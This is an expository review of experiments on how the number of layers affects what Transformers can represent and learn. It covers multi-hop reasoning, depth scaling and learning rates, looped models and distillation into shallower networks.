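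The Transformer probably uses attention to count the 1s and its feed-forward block to memorise which counts are odd, so it makes mistakes on counts it has rarely seen. Composing the steps in pairs would avoid this problem, and about six layers would be enough for 40 symbols. The eight-layer model may have been able to represent that solution, but training produced one that uses less depth and generalises worse.

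Liu and colleagues got a Transformer to generalise to longer sequences by training it to write out each state before moving on and biasing its attention towards recent tokens, so that it did one small step at a time. Writing out the states without the attention bias did not help on longer sequences, because the model could ignore them and keep using its shortcut.

### Five more layers for twice the length

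Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to test how the longest sequence a model can handle depends on its number of layers. Each sequence was made of even permutations of five objects, with any of the 60 possible at each position, and the model had to output the running product. They used 100 million training sequences and counted a position as solved if the model was right at least 95% of the time.

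With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the best runs fit the formula

layers ≈ 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8.

About five more layers therefore double the length. They also varied the width of six-layer models from 128 to 1,024, which gave

length ≈ 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7.

Doubling the width adds only about seven symbols. According to the formulas, models of width 512 reach 23 symbols with 6 layers, 55 with 12, 132 with 18 and 313 with 24. A six-layer model would need a width of about 11,500 to reach 55 symbols, if the trend continued that far.

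The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their theoretical construction, and Merrill and Sabharwal take this as support for the theory. However, the trained models needed only about 18 layers for 128 symbols, while the construction needs 33. The theory therefore does not explain why the six-layer models fail beyond 23 symbols.

Six layers can do more than this on a closely related task. Liu and colleagues' best six-layer model, also of width 512, reached 98.8% on sequences of 100 symbols with the same group of permutations. The choice of inputs probably accounts for much of the difference. A block of four neighbours has only 3⁴ = 81 possible forms with three input symbols, whereas even a pair has 3,600 with 60 symbols. With so few forms, an early layer could learn to merge the whole block of four at once.

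The number of training runs may also matter. Liu and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs, while Merrill and Sabharwal reported the best of three to eight. Their 24-layer models had eight runs and some shallower ones only three, which slightly favours the deepest models. The formula still usefully summarises how depth and length trade off under one training recipe, but it doesn't give the longest sequence a six-layer model can represent.

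### When the shallower model also succeeds

If Transformers of two different depths both solve a task, any difference between them must be in how quickly or reliably they learn it. Chen and Zou found such a case in an experiment that also tested their theorems about one, two and three attention layers.

As the theorems predict, one-layer models could memorise sequences, but looking up answers in the prompt took two layers. The hardest task was to match patterns within the prompt. For example, if aa has the label 1 and ab has the label 2, then bb should have the label 1, because its letters are also the same. Models with one or two layers did no better than guessing, even on their training data, while models with three layers learned the task perfectly.

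A four-layer model learned the task faster than a three-layer one. Three layers are enough to represent the solution, and training finds it, so the fourth layer only speeds up learning. Chen and Zou suggest that additional layers let the model use more efficient methods. Additional heads did not have this benefit. With four examples in the prompt, a three-layer model with one head in its last layer learned faster than versions with several heads there.

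These experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary training because, on every task except memorisation, Chen and Zou set the first layer's attention weights to the pattern from their hand-built solution before training. They did this because models with random starting weights struggled even with enough layers. The three-layer model therefore only had to learn the last two steps of the solution. Like the models in the theorems, these models also had no feed-forward blocks.

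### How many examples stored facts require

The experiments so far mostly gave models as many new examples as they could use. Yao and colleagues instead limited the number of examples to see how many a model needs before it can chain together facts stored in its weights.

One experiment used 500 invented people, in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". Everyone in one group had a teacher, an instructor and so on in the next group. The training data contained all these facts in plain sentences, plus questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with their answers but no intermediate steps. The test questions combined the same facts in ways that the training questions did not. The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and random starting weights.

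With 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of new two-hop questions correctly. Three and four hops took far more training questions:

| Training questions | Accuracy, three hops | Accuracy, four hops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | (only 800,000 exist) | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | (only 800,000 exist) | 100% |

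On the larger dataset, the number of training questions needed rose about tenfold with each hop. On a smaller one, with 250 people and 10 relations, two hops took 4,000 questions, three took 20,000 and four took 80,000. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. These estimates, from three chain lengths, are rough because the researchers tried only a few training set sizes, and none below 20,000 questions for two hops on the larger dataset.

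The share of possible questions that the model needs to be trained on falls with each extra hop. Each hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, so 20,000 is half of all the two-hop questions, 200,000 is a quarter of the three-hop ones, and 2 million is an eighth of the four-hop ones. The model therefore generalises, but only after training on a large share of the possible questions.

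More varied training questions also reduced the number of training steps needed. In one run with 400,000 three-hop questions, the model reached 100% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with about 10% when it trained on 200,000 questions. Comparisons of learning speed at different depths can therefore depend on the size of the training set.

To find out why the data requirement grows so fast, Yao and colleagues limited the number of relations that could appear in the first two hops of a four-hop question. With only one possible relation at each of these hops, 20,000 questions were enough, and the requirement climbed steeply as they allowed more. They conclude that the model needs so much data because there are many possible combinations of relations, not because it has to combine four facts. The test does not fully separate these two explanations, because if the first two relations never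 change, the model can store their combined result for each of the 100 starting people and answer with fewer look-ups.

### Changing the depth with the data fixed

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers on the smaller set. They trained each model on the number of questions that had been enough for a 12-layer model, which was 4,000 for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
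|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Models needed three layers to reach at least 95% on two-hop questions, four on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions. This fits the idea that a model needs one layer per hop, plus one. Yao and colleagues' test of a 12-layer model is also consistent with this. They replaced what the model had computed at one layer with the result from a question that had a different person at one of the hops. Changing the person at the first hop had the most effect in the first layer, changing the person at the second hop had an effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing the person at later hops had an effect in deeper layers.

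But chains of up to four hops are too short to show that the required depth grows linearly. Pointer doubling on facts in the prompt would take three, three and four layers for two, three and four hops, at most one layer fewer than linear growth would require. The two-layer model was also more accurate on four hops than on three, although four hops should have been harder if the number of layers were the only limit. The training set for four hops was four times as large, which probably explains the reversal and suggests that too little data, as well as too few layers, limited the shallow models.

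Two layers may be enough to represent the four-hop task, because each layer could look up the result of two hops at once. Each layer would need a table of two-hop facts. With 50 people in each group and 10 relations, that table has 50 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 entries. A feed-forward block in this model has 4.7 million weights, so the tables should fit. However, the model would have to learn them from four-hop answers alone, and it apparently did not.

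Adding layers beyond the minimum did little or nothing to reduce the data needed. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which have 24 and 36 layers and are also wider, on the smaller set. With 40,000 four-hop questions, the models with 12, 24 and 36 layers reached 9.2%, 10.2% and 11.0% accuracy. With 80,000, they reached 96.4%, 99.8% and 99.6%. All three models therefore needed between 40,000 and 80,000 questions to learn the task, so a difference of less than a factor of two would not show up in this test. The larger models also had only one run each.

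In the k-hop experiments with facts in the prompt, extra depth reduced the data needed when the shallower model was close to the minimum depth. With unlimited data, four layers were enough for four hops. With only 1,000 training prompts, every model failed on long chains, but a six-layer model did far better than a four-layer one on three hops. Four layers can represent the three-hop solution, so the four-layer model failed because it had too little data. With 3,000 prompts, all depths came close to their results with unlimited data.

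After training on the 1,000 prompts, the six-layer model had heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 that followed one hop per layer. The four-layer model had only two such layers, enough for two hops but not three. Neither model had learned pointer doubling, which would have let the four-layer model reach the third hop within its four layers. Following one hop per layer seems easier to learn from little data but takes more layers. Extra depth makes room for this simpler method, so it may reduce the data needed even when a shallow solution exists.

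That would also explain why increasing the depth to 24 and 36 layers did little to reduce the training data needed for stored facts. The 12-layer model already had more layers than it needed to follow one hop at a time. It lacked examples of the many combinations of relations, which extra layers do not supply.

### Easier examples first

The order of the training data can matter more than the number of layers. Yao and colleagues trained the 12-layer model with a curriculum, in which easier examples come first. They started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop questions. This cut the number of four-hop questions needed for perfect accuracy on four hops from 2 million to 100,000, with the same total number of training steps. Three hops took 40,000 questions instead of 200,000.

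The curriculum reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000, but it also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions. Counting these, the total was 232,000, about a ninth of the 2 million needed without the curriculum. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of hops, though far more slowly.

Yao and colleagues found that the order of the training questions also mattered. When they mixed the same two-hop and three-hop questions into the data from the start, the model did only a little better than without them and still needed 2 million questions to learn four hops. In the theory by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, adding shorter chains to the data was enough to remove the exponential scaling.

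Yao and colleagues found that, without a curriculum, the look-ups for the first three hops appeared together, at around the 17,000th training step. With a curriculum, the first look-up appeared early, and later stages built on it. This is probably because a correct first hop does not improve the answer to a four-hop question until the other look-ups also work, so the model gets little training signal for learning that hop. On a two-hop question, only one other look-up has to work. Extra layers do not provide this signal, which fits the finding that GPT-2 Medium and Large needed about as much data as the 12-layer model.

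Merrill and Sabharwal could not train their permutation models directly on long sequences. They think errors on early symbols make the training signal from later ones too noisy, because each state depends on all the states before it. They therefore started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages, up to 128 or 512. Their formula for depth and length describes models trained this way. Without the staged training, even models with enough layers would have failed on long sequences, and the experiment would probably have shown little benefit from depth.

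## Language-model pretraining at different depths

To study the effect of depth on ordinary text, researchers also have to train models of different shapes on the same data and compare them. Early comparisons suggested that extra layers help mainly by speeding up learning.

### Larger models learn faster

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536 on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. RoBERTa is a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. People with limited hardware usually trained a small model until its loss stopped falling, but in these experiments deeper and wider models reached the same loss in fewer training steps.

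Each step takes longer in a larger model, so they also timed the steps on a single GPU. The larger models still reached a low loss sooner, and the most efficient strategy was to train a very large model and stop long before it converged. The benefit of size had a limit, since in a translation task a six-layer model with a width of 2,048 learned more slowly in wall-clock time than one with a width of 1,024.

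They then trained models of different sizes for the same time, about 11.6 days each, and compressed them by storing the weights in fewer bits or deleting the smallest ones. Large models lost less accuracy, so a heavily compressed large model was the best choice at most memory sizes. Many of a large model's weights therefore seem useful mainly during training. This is the strongest form of the speed explanation, since the extra size helps training find a solution that takes far less memory to store.

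The experiment does not separate depth from size. At a fixed width, a 24-layer model has about eight times as many parameters as a three-layer one. Li and colleagues found that how fast a model learned depended mostly on its total number of parameters, and little on whether they came from depth or width. Deleting weights also leaves every layer in place, so a compressed 24-layer model still computes in 24 steps. Distillation into a shallower model would test whether fewer steps are enough. Because the models stopped training early, their losses are also weak evidence of where each depth would have ended up.

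### The same parameters in more layers

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept the parameter count fixed by shrinking the feed-forward blocks as they added layers. They trained every model on 131 billion tokens of web text. The table compares a one-layer model with the best model of the same size. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

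| Parameters | Layers in the best model | Perplexity of one layer relative to the best | Loss gap (nats) | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 times | 0.46 | 3,200 |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 times | 0.62 | 980 |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 times | 0.69 | 350 |

Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. Going from one layer to two made a large difference, and going from two to four made a much smaller one. The loss rose again past the best depth, starting roughly where the feed-forward blocks became narrower than their input vectors. The best depth grew with model size, as Levine and colleagues had found.

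In this design, every added layer brings a full set of attention weights, so the deeper models also have more attention weights and smaller feed-forward blocks. The loss might have started to rise at a different depth if the researchers had narrowed the whole model instead.

They also fine-tuned the models on four tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In one test, the model translates sentences into a formal notation, and a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Deeper models generally did better, but on three of the four tests the benefit levelled off after two to six layers, whatever the model's size. In two tests, they separated familiar words in new roles from new sentence structures, and the benefit was mostly limited to familiar words in new roles. Even deep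 models failed on new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

Petty and colleagues checked whether deeper models do better on these tests only because they have a lower loss. They fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in pretraining at which it had matched a shallower model's final perplexity. The deeper models still generalised better, although they had seen less text. Depth therefore changed what the models learned, as well as how soon they reached a given loss. It is still unclear whether the shallow models could not represent the better solution or could represent it but did not learn it.

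At a larger scale, *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Bilibili, compared models with 36 and 9 layers. Both had 1.01 billion parameters outside the embeddings and used the same amount of compute, so the 9-layer model was about twice as wide. The 36-layer model was consistently better, and Bilibili chose 36 layers for its released models. The report compared only two depths, so it does not show where the benefit of added depth ends.

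### When extra layers raise the loss

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, concluded the opposite, that most large language models are several times too deep. Among models with about seven billion parameters, one with 64 layers had a higher loss (2.417) than one with 32 layers (2.298). They also trained models of several depths at two smaller sizes, changing the width to keep the number of parameters at each size roughly constant.

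| Layers, about 1 billion parameters | Loss | Layers, about 3 billion parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

These figures are compatible with the Bilibili result, because the two studies looked at different parts of the same U-shaped curve. At one billion parameters, both 24 and 48 layers beat 12, so a 36-layer model would probably beat a 9-layer one here. The best depth rose from 24 layers at one billion parameters to 40 at three billion. This contradicts the advice in *The Depth Delusion* never to use more layers than 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width, which would limit the best three-billion-parameter model to 19 layers.

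Model size explains little of the rise in loss on the deep side of the curve. The paper gives two parameter counts for the 64-layer model, 6.38 and 7.08 billion, and the model's depth and width imply the first. By that count, it is about 7% smaller than the 32-layer model. Under an older scaling law, in which loss is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076, this difference accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.12-nat rise.

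In a separate comparison at a fixed width of 512, a 16-layer model had a loss of 3.435 and a 24-layer model a loss of 3.468. The 24-layer model can compute anything the 16-layer one can. Overfitting can't explain its higher loss, since Fahim and Karim measured the loss on text that the model was seeing for the first time. So if the difference is real, training failed to find a solution that the deeper model can represent. However, the difference is small, each model had a single run, and the loss fell back to 3.441 with 32 layers.

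Fahim and Karim blame weak gradients. After 1,000 training steps, the gradients in their models shrank exponentially on the way back to the first layers. This explanation is incomplete because their optimiser, a version of Adam, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size and so largely corrects for weak gradients. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Fahim and Karim used the same peak value, 0.0003, for every model from 2 to 80 layers, and did not scale down each layer's contribution in deep models. They acknowledge that methods for stabilising deep training might reduce the effect.

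### Scaling the learning rate with depth

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. All the layers are updated to reduce the same loss, so their changes tend to push the output in the same direction. One training step can therefore change the output about L times as much with L layers as with one, so a learning rate that suits a shallow model can be too high for a deep one.

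In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested CompleteP, a rule that multiplies each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a factor proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The contributions then add up to about the same total at any depth. They trained models with 2 to 128 layers under this rule and three others. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same at every depth under CompleteP but drifted with depth under the other rules, including the standard one. When the researchers tuned these settings on a two-layer model and reused them for deeper models, only CompleteP gave steady improvements from extra depth.

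One of the rival rules multiplies both each layer's contribution and the learning rate by 1/√L. This keeps the total change constant too, but each layer's weights barely move in a deep model. *Loo-P beyond Language* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy layer that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The layer is scaled by L^(−α) and the learning rate by L^(α−1). One step changes a and b by about ηL^(α−1) each, where η is the base learning rate, so the product of the two changes is η²L^(2α−2). Multiplying by the layer's scale and adding up L layers gives η²L^(α−1). With α = 1, this joint effect is the same at any depth. With α = ½, as in the rival rule, it shrinks as 1/√L, so at 128 layers it is only 9% of its size in a one-layer model. Each layer then learns little beyond a linear correction to its starting point, which Dey and colleagues call lazy learning.

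Dey and colleagues used CompleteP, which corrects for depth as well as width, to compare model shapes again at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters. An influential earlier study, which used the standard rule, had found that the best width was about 100 times the number of layers. With CompleteP, the best ratio stayed below about 60, and a ratio of 10 was still close to the best. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a ratio of 60 corresponds to about 33 layers and a ratio of 10 to about 108. Compared with a rule that corrects only for width, CompleteP reduced training compute by 11.8% at the best shape and by 34.4% in a model with 179 layers.

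Fahim and Karim trained on the same dataset. Their 80-layer model had a width of 1,024, a width-to-depth ratio of about 13, and its loss was 5.6% above the best loss among models of that size. Much of the penalty for deep models in *The Depth Delusion* therefore probably comes from the training recipe. This is an inference, because nobody has repeated the seven-billion-parameter comparison with CompleteP.

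The choice of learning rate can also skew comparisons that favour depth. In a separate test for the Index report, a one-billion-parameter model did clearly better throughout training with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 than with 0.0002. The comparison of 36 and 9 layers may therefore depend partly on the learning rate.

### Whether shallow models catch up

If depth only made learning faster, a shallow model would eventually catch up with a deeper one of the same size. None of these studies trained models of several depths until all of them had stopped improving, but some came close. Petty and colleagues' smallest models were trained on about 3,200 tokens per parameter, 160 times the 20 tokens per parameter that Dey and colleagues used as the efficient amount. The one-layer model was still 0.46 nats behind, and more training of the same kind seems unlikely to close such a gap. In the Index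 report, too, the 9-layer model stayed behind the 36-layer one.

Longer training may reduce the harm a poor learning rate does to deep models, while the disadvantage of having only one or two layers persists. When Dey and colleagues trained each model on 300 million tokens, the choice of learning rate had a large effect. It mattered much less when they trained with 20 tokens per parameter, although they also tuned the batch size and weight decay in those runs. More tokens do not always remove the harm from a poor learning rate, since it remained in the seven-billion-parameter models in *The Depth Delusion*, which also had about 20 tokens per parameter.

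Even a persistent gap does not prove that the shallow model lacks capacity, as the multiplication experiments showed. Two kinds of experiment help distinguish a lack of capacity from difficulty in learning. One changes how a model acquires its depth, and the other changes what the depth consists of.

### Adding layers during training

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models that started with only a few layers and gained four more at each of several stages. In one method, MIDAS, the new layers are copies of a block of four near the middle of the model. In the other, LIDAS, they are copies of the layers around the exact middle. The copies then change separately as training continues. The finished model has the same architecture, and therefore the same capacity, as one that had all its layers from the start, so any difference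 between the two comes from training.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, reached a loss of 1.96 when trained at full depth throughout. MIDAS and LIDAS, which add layers during training, reached 1.97 and 1.96. Growing the model made training 1.29 times as fast and took less compute because the early steps ran through fewer layers. The model therefore did not need its full depth from the start to reach about the same loss. This is evidence against the idea that depth mainly speeds up learning early in training, at least as measured by loss.

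The grown models were better at reasoning, however:

| Test, 1.7 billion parameters | All layers from the start | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 13.8% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Small synthetic reasoning tasks | 34.8% | 40.9% | 47.3% |
| Word problems, after extra training on mathematical text | 23.3% | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic tasks, after extra training on mathematical text | 42.8% | 55.5% | 53.0% |

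The ordinary model could represent whatever the grown models learned, but ordinary training did not produce it. On one synthetic task, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to their last layer. This suggests that ordinary training leaves some of the benefit of depth unused, so studies that use it to compare depths can underestimate what the extra layers can do. The results were less consistent in a 360-million-parameter model, where MIDAS scored below the ordinary model on the synthetic tasks before the extra training.

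### More steps with the same parameters

Just after a growth stage, the model applies the same weights twice. A looped model reuses weights like this throughout training. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two comparisons in their survey of such models, *Looped Transformers*. The first keeps the parameters fixed and adds passes through the same layers, which tests whether more sequential steps help. The second keeps the number of steps fixed and replaces distinct layers with repeated ones, which tests whether the layers need weights of their own.

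The first comparison, in *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used two GPT-2-style models. The small one had 12 layers and a width of 768, and the medium one had 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Each trained on 50 billion tokens with one, three, five or seven passes through its layers.

| Passes | Loss, small model | Loss, medium model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.863 | 2.626 |
| 3 | 2.792 | 2.563 |
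| 5 | 2.768 | 2.544 |
| 7 | 2.751 | 2.528 |

Extra passes through the same layers lowered the loss every time without adding parameters. The models saw more than 150 tokens per parameter, so faster learning alone is an unlikely explanation. Adding distinct layers helped more, however. With seven passes, the small model applied 84 layers and used about twice as much compute as the medium model did in one pass, yet its loss was 0.125 higher. Looping closed slightly less than half of the original gap between the two models.

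Looped models also need their own version of depth scaling. Separate layers each receive their own update, but a looped layer adds up the gradients from all its passes, and the resulting update takes effect in every pass. If the passes reinforce one another, seven passes can make one update's effect up to 49 times as large as in a single pass, compared with seven times as large with separate layers. The *DeepLoop* paper therefore scales each layer's contribution down more strongly as the number of passes grows. In single runs, its losses were 0.019 and 0.028 lower than those of a standard looped model at seven passes, and there was no difference at one pass. The two versions also normalise the vectors in different places, so the scaling may not account for all of the gain.

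### The same steps with fewer parameters

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compared ordinary Transformers with looped ones that reuse some of their layers. Every model applied 20 layers. The first two and last two always had their own weights, while the middle 16 were either all distinct or a shorter block repeated two, four or eight times. At the same width, the looped models therefore used about the same compute as the ordinary one but had 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters, respectively. The researchers trained 116 models at six compute budgets, the largest about 46 times the smallest.

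The looped models had higher losses at every budget. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two repeats, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. To summarise this, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of repeats. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one. If φ were 0, repeating would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so repeating a block four times makes it worth about 1.9 times its parameters. For example, a looped model of 410 million parameters with four repeats performed about as well as an ordinary model of 580 million, but cost as much to train as one of a billion.

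The gap did not close with more compute. At a budget about 20 times larger than the largest in the main experiments, the model with four repeats was still 0.061 nats behind. The models were also larger at that budget, so this is not a test of training one model for longer, but it makes it unlikely that the looped models were merely slow to train. Schwethelm and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each number of repeats at one width, and the best values agreed.

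φ depends on the training method and the architecture. Some looped models save compute by sending gradients back through only the last few passes. This lowered φ to 0.38, so each repeat became less useful, even though the loss improved overall. Adding several parallel residual streams between passes raised φ to 0.65. Some of the apparent lack of capacity in looped models may therefore come from using the repeated layers poorly.

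Xu and colleagues found further room for improvement. They scaled each layer's contribution in inverse proportion to both the number of distinct layers and the number of passes, as CompleteP does for ordinary models. They also gave attention more weight than the feed-forward blocks, and earlier passes more weight than later ones. All the models in their comparison applied 20 layers of width 768 and trained on 15 billion tokens:

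| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 distinct layers | 191 million | 2.532 |
| Simple loop | 106 million | 2.614 |
| Loop with adjusted contributions | 106 million | 2.568 |

The adjustments removed slightly more than half of the gap. The rest could come from missing parameters or from further flaws in the training recipe, and this comparison does not show which. The result also depends on the task. When Xu and colleagues reconstructed three-dimensional scenes from photographs, a looped model with 35% fewer parameters slightly outperformed the ordinary one at the same compute. They suggest that refining a scene can reuse one operation, while predicting text requires more distinct ones, but they did not isolate the cause.

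The benefit of further passes may run out. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models in which each feed-forward block contains many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. It fits a formula in which each pass adds less than the one before and the total gain approaches a finite limit. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a formula in which the gain in effective parameters can grow without bound. The two formulas are hard to distinguish over a few passes, and the falling gains in the *DeepLoop* experiments fit either one.

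### What the repeated layers lack

An ablation in Jaggi's *Tying the Loop* (2026) suggests which weights need to differ between layers. The model was a 32-layer mixture of experts. The first two and last two layers kept their own weights, and the 28 in between were a pair of layers repeated 14 times. Sharing all the main components raised the loss from 3.432 to 3.553. Giving each layer its own router, the part that chooses the experts, lowered the loss by only 0.005. Also giving each layer its own attention weights lowered it by a further 0.058, about half of the increase caused by sharing.

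Separate attention weights let each layer retrieve different information, while shared experts can still process whatever it retrieves. The result fits the theory that depth helps in large part by allowing chained look-ups. But separate attention also increased the parameter count from 121 to 148 million, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model size.

Repeating layers seems to hurt reasoning less than it hurts text prediction. Le and colleagues describe a comparison by Saunshi and others in which every model trained on 250 billion tokens. A 12-layer block applied twice had a perplexity of 7.90, compared with 7.40 for 24 distinct layers, a gap of about 0.065 nats. On mathematical word problems, however, the looped model scored 34.3 and the ordinary one 29.3. Looped models with 8, 6 and 4 distinct layers, also repeated to make 24 steps, differed from the ordinary 24-layer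 model by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points in accuracy. All the looped models beat ordinary ones with the same number of distinct layers and fewer steps, so the extra steps helped.

The same pattern may explain why looped models sometimes match much larger ones. Jaggi reports that the two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion. Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters, matched a standard model with 1.3 billion on the same data. Parcae's result is close to the 410-to-580 ratio that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, while Ouro's is about twice as large. Schwethelm and colleagues note that results like Ouro's take proportionally more training compute, because each pass uses as much compute as the same number of new layers. They write that, at equal compute, looped models do worse than ordinary models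 on loss and factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning.

The Ouro experiments also tested memorisation. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter on synthetic facts, so extra passes did not let a model hold more facts. The extra passes did preserve or improve its ability to combine facts over several hops. By this measure, they add usable computation, but replacing the knowledge held in the missing layers takes more parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter looped model can therefore match a much larger one only on tasks that are not limited by stored knowledge.

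## Copying a deep model into a shallower one

Distillation is an indirect way to check whether a shallow model can represent a better solution than ordinary training finds. Researchers train a deep model, the teacher, on the original data, and then train a shallower model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the student matches the teacher, but the same shallow architecture did worse when trained on the original data, then the shallow model can represent a solution as good as the teacher's, and ordinary training failed to find it.

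Comparing the student with the same shallow model trained the ordinary way is essential, because ordinary training might have found the shallow solution too. Without that comparison, a successful student shows only that the teacher had more layers than its function requires. The number of steps the student computes in sequence also matters, because a student that loops over very few layers can compute as many steps as its teacher.

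### Shallow networks that copied deep ones

*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) used model compression, an existing method for making models smaller, to test whether networks need depth. Ba and Caruana trained networks to recognise phonemes, the sounds that make up words, in the TIMIT speech recordings. Their teacher, the model to be copied, averaged the outputs of nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole input.

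| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | teacher | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | teacher | 20.0% |
| One convolutional network | 13 million | labels | 19.5% |
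| Teacher | 125 million | labels | 18.5% |

Making the shallow network wider did not help when it was trained on labels. When trained on the teacher's outputs, the small shallow network slightly outperformed the three-layer network of the same size. All the networks were trained on the same 1.1 million examples, so the improvement did not come from extra data.

The teacher's outputs contain more information than labels do. Ba and Caruana trained the student on logits, the scores a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the logits for three phonemes are 10, 20 and 30, the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. Training on these probabilities would teach the student almost nothing about the first two phonemes, but the logits show how the teacher ranks them. Ba and Caruana also found that shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before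 they had learned an accurate function, and that copying a teacher reduced the overfitting, which suggests that the shallow networks' weakness was in generalising from labels.

They wrote that they saw little evidence of limited capacity in shallow networks. That is fair for the comparison with the three-layer network, although the student had the advantage of learning from a teacher more accurate than either network. It is less convincing for the convolutional network, because the largest student had 14 times as many parameters and was still half a point less accurate.

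The student also did worse than a deeper network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with a single convolutional layer and 70 million parameters had an error of 21.8% when trained on labels and 14.2% when trained to copy an ensemble of four networks. A single network with three convolutional layers reached 12.0% with about a thirtieth of the parameters. The student copied the ensemble using a million extra unlabelled images, so we can't attribute all of its improvement to the teacher's outputs.

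### Image models that needed several layers

In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a better teacher and smaller students. The teacher averaged 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and was 93.8% accurate. For every type of student, they automatically searched over the learning rate, layer widths and other settings.

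| Convolutional layers | Labels, 10 million parameters | Teacher, 10 million | Teacher, 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

With 10 million parameters, networks with four convolutional layers were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than networks with one when trained on labels, and 5.3 points more accurate when trained on the teacher's outputs. Distillation therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. Extra width closed little of the rest, since a student with two convolutional layers and one million parameters (87.9%) was more accurate than a student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters.

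The four-layer students came within 0.2 points of the best single eight-layer network that Urban and colleagues trained on labels. In this task, the last four of the eight layers seem to have helped mainly with training. The first few layers apparently did something that a shallower student of this size could not copy.

The word "apparently" is necessary because, as Urban and colleagues point out, a student that succeeds proves that such a network can match its teacher, but one that fails may simply have been trained poorly. Their search over settings makes poor training less likely but doesn't rule it out. The thresholds also don't carry over to Transformers, because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, while an attention layer can read the whole input.

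### Robot control with six layers instead of 18

In *Shallow-π*, Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026) distilled two 18-layer Transformers, π0 and π0.5, into six-layer students. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, the teachers succeeded 95% and 96% of the time on average, and their students 94% and 95%. Distillation lowered the success rate more on the longest tasks, from 92% to 85% for π0 and from 93% to 90% for π0.5.

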